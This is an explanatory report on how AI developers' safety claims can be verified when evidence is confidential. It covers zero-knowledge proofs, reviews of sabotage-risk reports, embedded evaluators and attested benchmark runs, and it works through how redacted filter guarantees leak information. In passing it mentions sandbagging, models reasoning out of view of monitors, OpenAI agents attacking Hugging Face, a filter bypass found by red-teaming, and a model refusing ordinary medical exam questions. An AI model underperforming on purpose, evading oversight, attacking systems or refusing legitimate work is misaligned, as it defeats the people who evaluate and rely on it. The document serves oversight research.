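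The architecture-hiding methods by Cong and colleagues leak much less through proof length, because their proofs grow only with the logarithm of $nM$, where $M$ is the number of matrices and $n$ is their width. If a proof got longer by a fixed amount each time $nM$ doubled, a network with 64 matrices of width 4,096 would have a proof as long as one with 256 matrices of width 1,024, though the first network has four times as many parameters. If sixteen lengths were possible, the length would leak at most 4 bits, and the developer could prevent even that by padding every proof to the longest length.

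### Is the committed model the one in use?

A robustness proof applies to the network the developer committed to. A customer who sends an image to the developer's server can't tell from the proof whether that network produced the answer. Allen and colleagues point out that a provider might substitute a cheaper compressed model, or one without the advertised safety training.

The developer could attach a proof to every answer, showing that it came from the weights behind the same commitment. ZKAUDIT links training and audit in this way, by including in the audit proof a hash of the weights that must match the published one. But proving every answer takes a lot of computation. Allen and colleagues describe a faster check, in which the provider commits to every neuron's value for each answer. The checker picks an output neuron at random and traces a path back to the input, verifying the values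 and weights on that path. This adds only milliseconds and should expose a model that behaves differently enough from the advertised one, but it doesn't yet protect against a provider that fabricates the values. Secure hardware can also tie an answer to a particular model.

Even if the provider is honest, PANDA's proof may be about a different network from the one the server runs. This happens if the proof covers the quantised copy and the server runs the network with floating-point numbers.

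### The distance to frontier models

PANDA's largest network has 2.9 million parameters, while a small chatbot has billions. By the $m^2n^3$ rule, a plain network with 32 layers of width 4,096, or about half a billion parameters, would need about 4,096 times as much work, which is around 11 days on one core for a single input.

More processors could shorten the wait, but they wouldn't tighten CROWN's bounds. Loose bounds already rule out this kind of proof for large Transformers, and cryptography can't hide a proof that nobody has found. PANDA's method also covers only feed-forward networks whose activation functions act on each neuron separately, which excludes attention.

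Researchers have made more progress on proofs that a language model computed its answer correctly, though Allen and colleagues still describe these systems as early-stage. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites an unreviewed preprint that reports 150 seconds per token on one core for Llama-3 8B, at which rate a 500-token answer would take about 21 hours. It also covers Attestable, a start-up that announced in August 2026 that it had made such proofs practical, with early results on a single graphics processor. Even if that claim holds up, the proof would show only that a particular model wrote the answer, and a correctly computed answer can still be harmful.

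## Who can check premises that the public cannot see?

Today's zero-knowledge proofs cannot verify most premises in a safety case for a large language model. One such premise might be that a new model is only a modest improvement on a predecessor that caused no trouble. If the developer withholds the supporting figures, either someone else has to check them or readers have to trust the developer.

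The developer can show the full text to an outside reviewer, let evaluators work inside the company, or run a test on secure hardware that signs a record of what it ran.

| Who or what checks | What the checker sees | What the public sees | Whom readers must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewer | The unredacted document, and the developer's answers to questions | The redacted document and the reviewer's opinion | The reviewer, and the developer to have supplied accurate and complete material |
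| Embedded evaluator | Internal systems, records and staff, within agreed limits | A report or summary, after any redactions | The evaluator, and the developer to have kept nothing important out of view |
| Secure hardware | The weights and the test, inside a sealed program | A score and a signed identifier for the model | The chip maker, and whoever has physical control of the machine |

### Reviewers who read the full text

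METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. The earliest review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), concerns Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against their developer's wishes. METR received the redacted and unredacted versions of the report, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, and sample data from earlier tests. It also interviewed employees.

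Anthropic had removed details of how it filters training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. It cited the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity. METR assessed the scope of the redactions, the stated reasons, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any redaction was material to METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions justified. It also confirmed that the public version marks each redaction where it occurs, which someone with only that version cannot check.

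One set of redactions did affect METR's assessment. Anthropic had told METR how much the "effective compute" behind its models had grown, which is an estimate of the computation a model would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. The figure helped METR rule out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, but a rival could use it to estimate how quickly Anthropic was improving its methods. At METR's suggestion, the final report mentions that METR received the estimate but omits the figure, which METR thought was the right compromise.

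METR had to take some things on trust too. It gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its review depended on and asked the company to confirm them, but it could not publish the answers. It followed up on some points in writing and in calls, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. An outside reviewer can ask good questions and notice inconsistent answers, but it cannot independently inspect the company's records.

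In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. In footnotes, Anthropic attributed four of the public version's five redactions to "intellectual property protection" and the other to "public safety reasons". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, one of the four is commercially sensitive but contains no intellectual property, and the public safety footnote should also have mentioned operational security. METR thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. None of this changed METR's conclusions much. SB 53's redaction clause doesn't require anyone to compare redacted text with the stated reasons in this way.

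Much of the hidden evidence was in Anthropic's private answers to more than two dozen questions, rather than in the report. METR did not review whether each answer should have been public, but it tried to show where the answers had influenced its judgement. When an answer resolved an objection, METR kept the objection in its review and labelled it as resolved by private correspondence. When an answer only made an objection less serious, METR noted the change.

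These notes vary in how much detail they give. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, and METR at first had a significant objection to how little the report explained about the scan. Anthropic then told METR that the scan had failed on 4 percent of the environments and that people had checked those for anything worse than usual. METR downgraded the objection and published the 4 percent figure, so readers can judge how much the gap matters. In another case, METR wanted to know why Opus 4.6 refused fewer tasks related to AI safety research than earlier models. Anthropic explained the cause, and METR withdrew the objection without repeating the explanation, so readers know only that METR accepted it.

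A reviewer's agreement with a conclusion can mislead readers who don't know the reasons for it. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research and development. METR agreed, but considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It relied partly on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also lists nonpublic evidence, including results of internal monitoring and the questions from a staff survey. METR published its original review alongside the updated one and recommends reading the original, so readers can still see what it objected to before Anthropic's corrections.

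### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside the company can look for evidence that a document leaves out. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test how the company monitors its own AI agents. CNA reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that never left the premises.

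The two organisations gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. They could not disclose those redactions on their own, though they could in some earlier evaluations. If the summary doesn't mention a part of the monitoring system, a reader can't tell whether the researchers found nothing there, left it out for brevity or had to remove it. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes.

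Later that August, METR published a report on its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, with more informative terms. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the report's opening statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. A reader who trusts METR can therefore treat the unmarked parts as complete.

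The same investigation shows why formal access may not be enough. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their findings.

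### Who controls the verdict

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But in October, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently moved on.

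Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The terms of its summer pilot had been stricter.

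The amount of control makes a large difference to what a verdict is worth. Suppose a hidden premise is false for 30 percent of models. An evaluator discovers this in 80 percent of those cases and never raises a false alarm. After a favourable verdict, the probability that the premise is false is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7} \approx 8\% .$$

If the company can redact the evidence but can't change the verdict, the probability is still 8 percent for anyone who trusts the evaluator. It is also 8 percent if the company can block a report but can't edit it. But blocking hides unfavourable verdicts, and readers will notice a missing report only if they know that a review took place. If the company can rewrite the verdict, every report may be favourable, so reading one leaves the probability at 30 percent.

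Evaluators could soften their verdicts even if no contract required it. If they reported half of their unfavourable findings as favourable to protect their access, a favourable verdict would lower the probability only to about 20 percent. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has drawbacks. The companies also choose who evaluates them. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter from evaluators that calls for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

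The companies fear that evaluators might take proprietary information to competitors. One person told Reuters that the parties had discussed barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. Outsiders might also steal the information from evaluators. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR nonpublic information and access to their most capable internal models, which makes METR an attractive target. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes that the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

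On October 15, Anthropic announced terms that give METR more freedom. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

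Six METR employees have third-tier access, with company hardware and office space. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, has first-tier access and for now needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish after the review.

Even in the third tier, METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes the last restriction more narrowly, as redactions of certain architecture details. Architecture can matter to a safety argument. For example, Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 relied partly on limits to the model's ability to reason in ways that people can't read, and some architectures might let a model do more of its reasoning that way. An evaluator can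 test for this through the model's behaviour, but would have better evidence with a description of the design.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can use an employee's statement only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so, so readers at least know where the gap is. thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

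### When the evidence is the secret

A redaction does the most damage when the company's secret is also the best evidence about the risk. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, is an example. It examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models because AI was doing some of the research. If each improvement sped up the next, safety work might not keep up. But anyone who knew what was producing the improvement could copy it.

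METR had an unusual amount of evidence. The newsletter thezvi quotes its list, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and efficiency, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic considered relevant information too sensitive to share even with METR. METR's full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic could redact anything nonpublic from the published version, and METR could disclose the redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted parts.

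METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be closer to 1.3 or 3. But METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR included a table of what it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

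Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the speedup could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster and increase the risks that worry METR. This is a stronger argument than commercial interest alone. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because it applies to nearly any effective research method and outsiders can't judge how much the missing details would help other developers.

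The public loses more when the evidence it can't see is open to interpretation. Two competent reviewers would probably interpret a verified effective-compute figure in much the same way, so one trusted reviewer may be enough. METR's evidence on acceleration often had several plausible interpretations. For example, METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it wasn't confident in its final view. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks. Other specialists might have interpreted the data differently, but they can't examine it.

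Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, raised this problem before the report came out. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for evaluators simply to "verify" or "audit" a company's claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. If only a few approved reviewers see the evidence, everyone else has to rely on judgements they can't examine, and the wider field can't develop the standards that an audit would need.

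A summary can also mislead readers without containing a false statement. In its public August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator. A reader of the public sentence could reasonably have imagined 1.3. "Roughly 2" would have been more informative, as METR pointed out, and would have given rivals very little help.

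In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

One remedy is to show the full report to several reviewers who don't depend on the company for access. If they reached their conclusions separately, the public would at least learn whether competent people disagreed about the same evidence. thezvi suggests that the US Congress should obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Sharing the report with more people makes a leak more likely than it would be with a single reviewer.

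### Hardware that signs a test result

Secure hardware could remove people from part of the process. Some processors have a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. *Remote attestation* lets someone elsewhere find out which program is running in it. Before the program starts, the chip computes a hash of the code. It then signs the hash with a secret key that the chip maker vouches for. Anyone with the maker's public certificate can check the signature.

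*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test an AI model when its developer and the auditor don't trust each other.

1. The two sides agree on a test program, and both inspect its code.
2. The program starts in the protected area, and both check the chip's signature to confirm that it is the version they agreed on.
3. The developer sends the weights and the auditor sends the test questions, both encrypted so that only this program can read them.
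4. The program runs the test and outputs the score with a hash of the weights.
5. The chip signs the output, and the public can check the signature.

The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the questions, so the developer can't train the next model on them. As with ZKAUDIT, the result itself discloses information, so the developer has to check what the program will print. A score on 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible values, so by the capacity formula it can leak at most about 10 bits about the model.

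Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and ran standard benchmarks on Llama-3.1, an open model. Secure hardware runs ordinary programs much faster than anyone can generate a zero-knowledge proof about them. At the 150 seconds per token reported in the unreviewed preprint mentioned earlier, proving a test of 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take more than two years on one processor core. A secure processor would take somewhat longer than an ordinary one to run the same test.

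This faster method requires trusting the chip. A zero-knowledge proof depends on mathematics that anyone can examine, but an attestation shows only that a message was signed with a key the manufacturer approved. The manufacturer could misuse its position, or a government could compel it to. Someone who extracted a key could also sign false results. In October 2025, researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory to obtain secrets from recent Intel and AMD secure processors, in some cases including attestation keys. The attack requires physical access, which an AI developer has if the test runs in its own data centre. A neutral data centre would be safer, but the developer would have to send its encrypted weights there.

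A signed score doesn't rule out weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance. It also doesn't show that the tested model is the one in use. Showing that would require a separate attestation from the server that answers requests.

METR's November assessment shows how much of a reviewer's work attested tests could replace. They would suit benchmark scores for unreleased models, because the weights are the only secret input and their hash identifies them, but they would not suit interviews with staff. Records of training compute are a partial fit. A program could read them in secret and publish only whether effective compute had grown by less than a factor of four, which would reveal at most one bit of information. But the signature would cover only the calculation, so a developer could feed the program false records. To prevent this, secure hardware would have to produce the records during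 training, or a person would have to inspect them.

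## How much is still exposed after a guarantee has been rewritten?

A developer who rewrites a guarantee usually has to combine several changes, such as rounding the bound and leaving out the training. An invented example shows their combined effect. A developer sells access to a chatbot and screens its replies with a filter meant to block instructions for making chemical weapons. A laboratory supplier wants to put the chatbot on its website. The supplier's rules allow this if the filter misses at most 5 percent of dangerous requests, because staff also check every order for hazardous chemicals.

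Readers know that the filter has one of 4 architectures, one of 4 training methods and one of 8 sizes, or scale bands. The chatbot behind it has one of 2 capability levels. That makes 256 possible systems, and if all are equally likely, the reader's uncertainty is 8 bits. With equal odds, the amount a reader learns depends only on the share of systems that still fit the statement, as *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) shows:

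$$\text{bits revealed} = \log_2 \frac{256}{\text{systems that still fit}} .$$

The developer has already described the architecture in a research paper, so 2 of the 8 bits are public. Real developers publish such papers too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's two-stage cascade, in which one classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier that uses more compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar design at Google. Cunningham and colleagues also report that they built the second stage of one version from Claude Haiku 4.5 and that the first stage was about a third as large. The baseline for a real filter may therefore include clues to its scale.

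### Three versions of one guarantee

The first version names all four attributes.

> In release 3.1 of our filter, a small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a language model with 3 billion parameters. We trained the filter on conversations that another model generated from a list of banned topics. Without the filter, the chatbot could give a novice substantial help with making a chemical weapon. Our red team sent 2,000 dangerous requests, and the filter missed 40. With 95 percent confidence, it misses at most 2.6 percent of requests like these. This guarantee assumes that real attackers use similar methods and that our server enforces the filter's decisions. An outside reviewer has examined the tests.

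Only one of the 256 systems fits, so this version reveals all 8 bits. It also reveals how many tests the developer ran, which the 8 bits don't include because testing effort isn't among the four attributes.

An outsider can check very little of this detail. Anyone with an account can send harmless chemistry questions and count the refusals, but sending dangerous ones may get the account closed. The refusals are also hard to interpret. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that the model refused ordinary medical exam questions, which don't resemble the content that Anthropic's biology and chemistry classifier is supposed to target. From outside, the researchers couldn't tell whether that classifier or something else was responsible. Checking the test requests, the scoring, the training records and the release number requires confidential access.

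The second version describes the filter by its inputs and outputs, rounds the bound and leaves out the training and scale.

> Release 3.1 of our filter is a two-stage cascade that reads each exchange between a user and the chatbot and allows or blocks the reply. Without the filter, the chatbot could give a novice substantial help with making a chemical weapon. With 95 percent confidence, the filter misses at most 5 percent of dangerous requests like those in our tests. This guarantee assumes that real attackers use similar methods and that our server applies the filter's decisions. The tests behind the 5 percent limit are confidential, but an outside reviewer has examined them.

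The statement fits any combination of the 4 training methods and 8 scale bands, so 32 systems remain possible and the statement reveals 3 bits. Two of those bits were already public. The third is the chatbot's capability level, which the supplier needs in order to judge how much depends on the filter.

This count assumes that a filter in any scale band could have met the 5 percent limit. If filters in the smaller bands couldn't, readers could infer something about the scale even from the rounded bound.

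The last two sentences follow *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), which advises developers who withhold evidence to disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

The third version covers only what the surrounding software enforces.

> Our server sends the chatbot's text to a user only after the filter has allowed it. If the filter blocks a reply, fails or does not respond within ten seconds, the server ends the reply and sends a fixed refusal.

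All 256 systems fit this version, so it reveals nothing about the four attributes. The ten-second limit has to be long enough for the largest filter, because a limit of a few milliseconds would have ruled out some of the scale bands.

The third version of the guarantee is narrow but useful, because it rules out an error that has happened in practice. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers* how they paid outsiders to attack an earlier Anthropic filter. One attack at first seemed to work on every test question, but they then found that a programming error had let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged a reply. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the filter recognises dangerous chemistry, and a filter that allowed everything would satisfy it.

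| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes named | All four | Architecture, capability | None |
| Bits revealed | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Bits beyond the baseline | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| What it promises | At most 2.6% of dangerous requests missed | At most 5% missed | No text reaches a user unless the filter allows it |
| What an outsider can check | Refusals of harmless questions, and the published architecture | The same | Whether text follows a refusal |
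| Who checks the rest | A confidential reviewer, for the tests, training and release; an auditor of the server | The same people | An auditor of the server |
| Enough for the supplier? | Yes | Yes | No |

For this buyer, the second version is the best of the three. It hides 5 more bits than the first and still supports the decision.

### Attacking the second version

Six months later, the same developer extends the guarantee to French. The new text mentions that the developer trained the filter on synthetic conversations and translated them into French. It also states that the filter misses at most 2.6 percent of dangerous requests in either language.

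The earlier guarantee gives the architecture and the capability level, and the later, French one gives the training method. Only 8 systems fit both guarantees, one in each scale band, so together they reveal 5 of the 8 bits needed to identify the system. The French guarantee may have seemed harmless because the training method alone leaves 64 systems.

The unrounded bound then helps a rival narrow down the scale. Suppose the rival trains filters of the same design in all eight bands and tests them on similar requests. The bounds fall steadily from 4.5 percent for the smallest filter to 1.1 percent for the largest, and repeated training runs vary by up to 0.3 points. The two middle bands give 2.8 and 2.4 percent, and their neighbours give 3.4 and 1.9 percent. Only the middle two are within 0.3 points of the published 2.6 percent, so the rival has learned 7 bits and has a 50 percent chance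 of guessing the exact system.

That inference needs a reliable link between scale and failure rate. Sharma and colleagues found one when they trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, with the larger ones consistently more robust. Evidence from other filters is mixed. *TRACE* (2026) also finds that larger models in the same family detect more. But it compares two filters built from the same 8-billion-parameter model, and the one trained on 2.8 million examples did better than the one trained on 1.19 million. In *UniGuard* (2026), moving from 0.6 billion parameters to 4 or 8 billion brought only marginal gains.

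*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that smaller models scored higher than larger ones in two families. For example, LlamaGuard-3 scored 59.9 percent with 1 billion parameters and 48.4 percent with 8 billion. A rival who assumed that bigger is better would have ranked these two in the wrong order. The rival in the example also doesn't have the developer's test requests, and an easier set would shift all eight bounds. The failure rate is therefore a clue to scale, and a rival who treats it as a measurement could be badly wrong.

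### The repair and its cost

If the French guarantee hasn't been released yet, the developer can delete the sentence about training and write "at most 5 percent of dangerous requests in English or French". The two guarantees together then reveal the same 3 bits as the first one alone.

The supplier loses nothing it needs, but a customer who requires a limit of 3 percent can no longer rely on the public text. The looser bound also allows more attacks to succeed. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have up to a 41 percent chance of succeeding at least once with the miss rate capped at 2.6 percent, and up to a 64 percent chance with it capped at 5 percent.

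Leaving out the training method can also hide a less obvious weakness in the tests. If the developer used the same model to write both the training conversations and the test requests, the filter may do well on the tests and badly against real attackers. A reader who knows about the synthetic conversations can ask about this, but otherwise the confidential reviewer has to think of it. Sharma and colleagues reduced the problem by building a separate test set of 5,681 attacks from techniques kept out of the training data. A reviewer could ask for such a test set without telling the public why.

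If the French guarantee is already public, the developer can only make the information out of date by changing the training method or the filter's size in the next release. It would then have to retrain and retest the filter for that purpose alone.

### The order of work

The developer could have caught the problem with a review before publication. Deciding what to protect should come first, because it's hard to judge a phrase without knowing that.

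1. **List the attributes worth hiding.** For each one, write down who could use it and how. The list for the chemistry filter should have included the number of tests.
2. **Subtract the baseline.** Search research papers, earlier guarantees and regulatory filings, and find out what an outsider could measure.
3. **Trace each phrase to an attribute.** Include titles, file names and numbers.
4. **Restate.** Replace each revealing phrase with a property of the inputs and outputs, a rounder number or a rule that the surrounding software enforces.
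5. **Confirm that the claim still supports its decision.** If it doesn't, put back the least revealing detail that would make it sufficient.
6. **Assign a checker to each hidden premise.** Name the person or organisation, and what they will see.
7. **Ask someone outside the team to infer what is missing.** If they succeed, go back to the third step.

Titles are easy to overlook in the third step. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for safety claims at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, and illustrates them with an invented paper whose test materials are confidential. The invented paper's title mentions "Constitutional Refusal Training", a model called "Frontier-7B" and a result below a critical capability threshold. From the title alone, a reader would learn the training method,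 the probable size of the model (7 billion parameters) and a limit on its capability.

The fifth step requires a written decision to compare the claim with. Barrett and colleagues, a team of six, spent about four person-months on their review but couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used its safety case to decide whether to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had meant it as research. They also couldn't tell whether "the AI model" included tools, memory and guardrails.

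A claim that supports one decision may not support another. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), the developer has to show that the expected large-scale harm stays below a threshold, so its red team measures how many harmful requests each member can get answered in a given time. The 5 percent limit is enough for the supplier, but it wouldn't justify the chatbot's original release, because it doesn't show how quickly a determined attacker would find a method that works repeatedly.

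For the sixth step, Vishwarupe and colleagues would let a confidential panel examine evidence that is too dangerous to publish. If that isn't possible, the developer has to narrow the claim and can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. By that rule, if no reviewer could see the chemistry tests, the developer would have to use something like the third version.

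The developer shouldn't decide alone what to withhold. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends a committee made up of the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside subject expert. The committee would sign a public log listing the categories of withheld material and a date for reconsidering the decision. Because the log is public, its categories need the same review as the guarantee.

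### Testing with an outsider

Data protection offers a model for the last step. Britain's data regulator, the ICO, recommends a "motivated intruder" test in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* for organisations that plan to release anonymised records. The intruder is reasonably competent, uses public records and AI chatbots, and asks people who might know more. *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* notes that a theoretical risk assessment alone often won't satisfy a court when a statistics office wants to withhold data.

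For the chemistry filter, the developer could ask ten outsiders to guess the scale band from public material alone, and another ten to guess it with the draft guarantee as well. Without the first group, the developer might blame the draft for correct guesses that people would have made anyway. Suppose one person in the first group and six in the second guess correctly. If the draft made no difference, the second group would do at least this much better only about 3 percent of the time, so the draft probably reveals something about scale. A smaller gap wouldn't prove that the draft is safe, because a rival may have more time, money and expertise than the volunteers.

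The ICO doesn't treat an educated guess about someone's identity as a data protection risk. A developer should be stricter, since a rival who is only 60 percent sure of a training method may still decide to try it.

The developer should repeat the test before each related publication. The ICO gives the example of a public authority that answered a researcher's yearly request for statistics three times and refused the fourth. By then the group had shrunk and more information about it was public.

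### What a reviewer can conclude without the numbers

The bit counts depend on invented odds and categories. If there were 40 equally likely training methods instead of 4, naming one would reveal 5.3 bits instead of 2. The eight failure rates are also guesses. Any attribute missing from the original list adds zero bits to the count, no matter how much the text reveals about it.

Anyone with the first version could write the second by deleting some details and rounding the bound. So whatever a reader believes beforehand or wants to know, the second version is on average no more useful than the first.

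A reviewer can also limit the leakage without knowing how likely each wording is. Suppose the developer commits to a form with eight possible wordings, in which only the architecture and the capability level can vary. By the capacity formula, this form leaks at most 3 bits. The French guarantee departed from such a form by adding a sentence about training and an unrounded number.

The third version reveals nothing, whatever the reader believed beforehand, provided that the developer would publish the same words about every system. If the developer used it only for filters that had failed to meet the 5 percent limit, a reader who knew this could tell from seeing the third version that the filter had failed.
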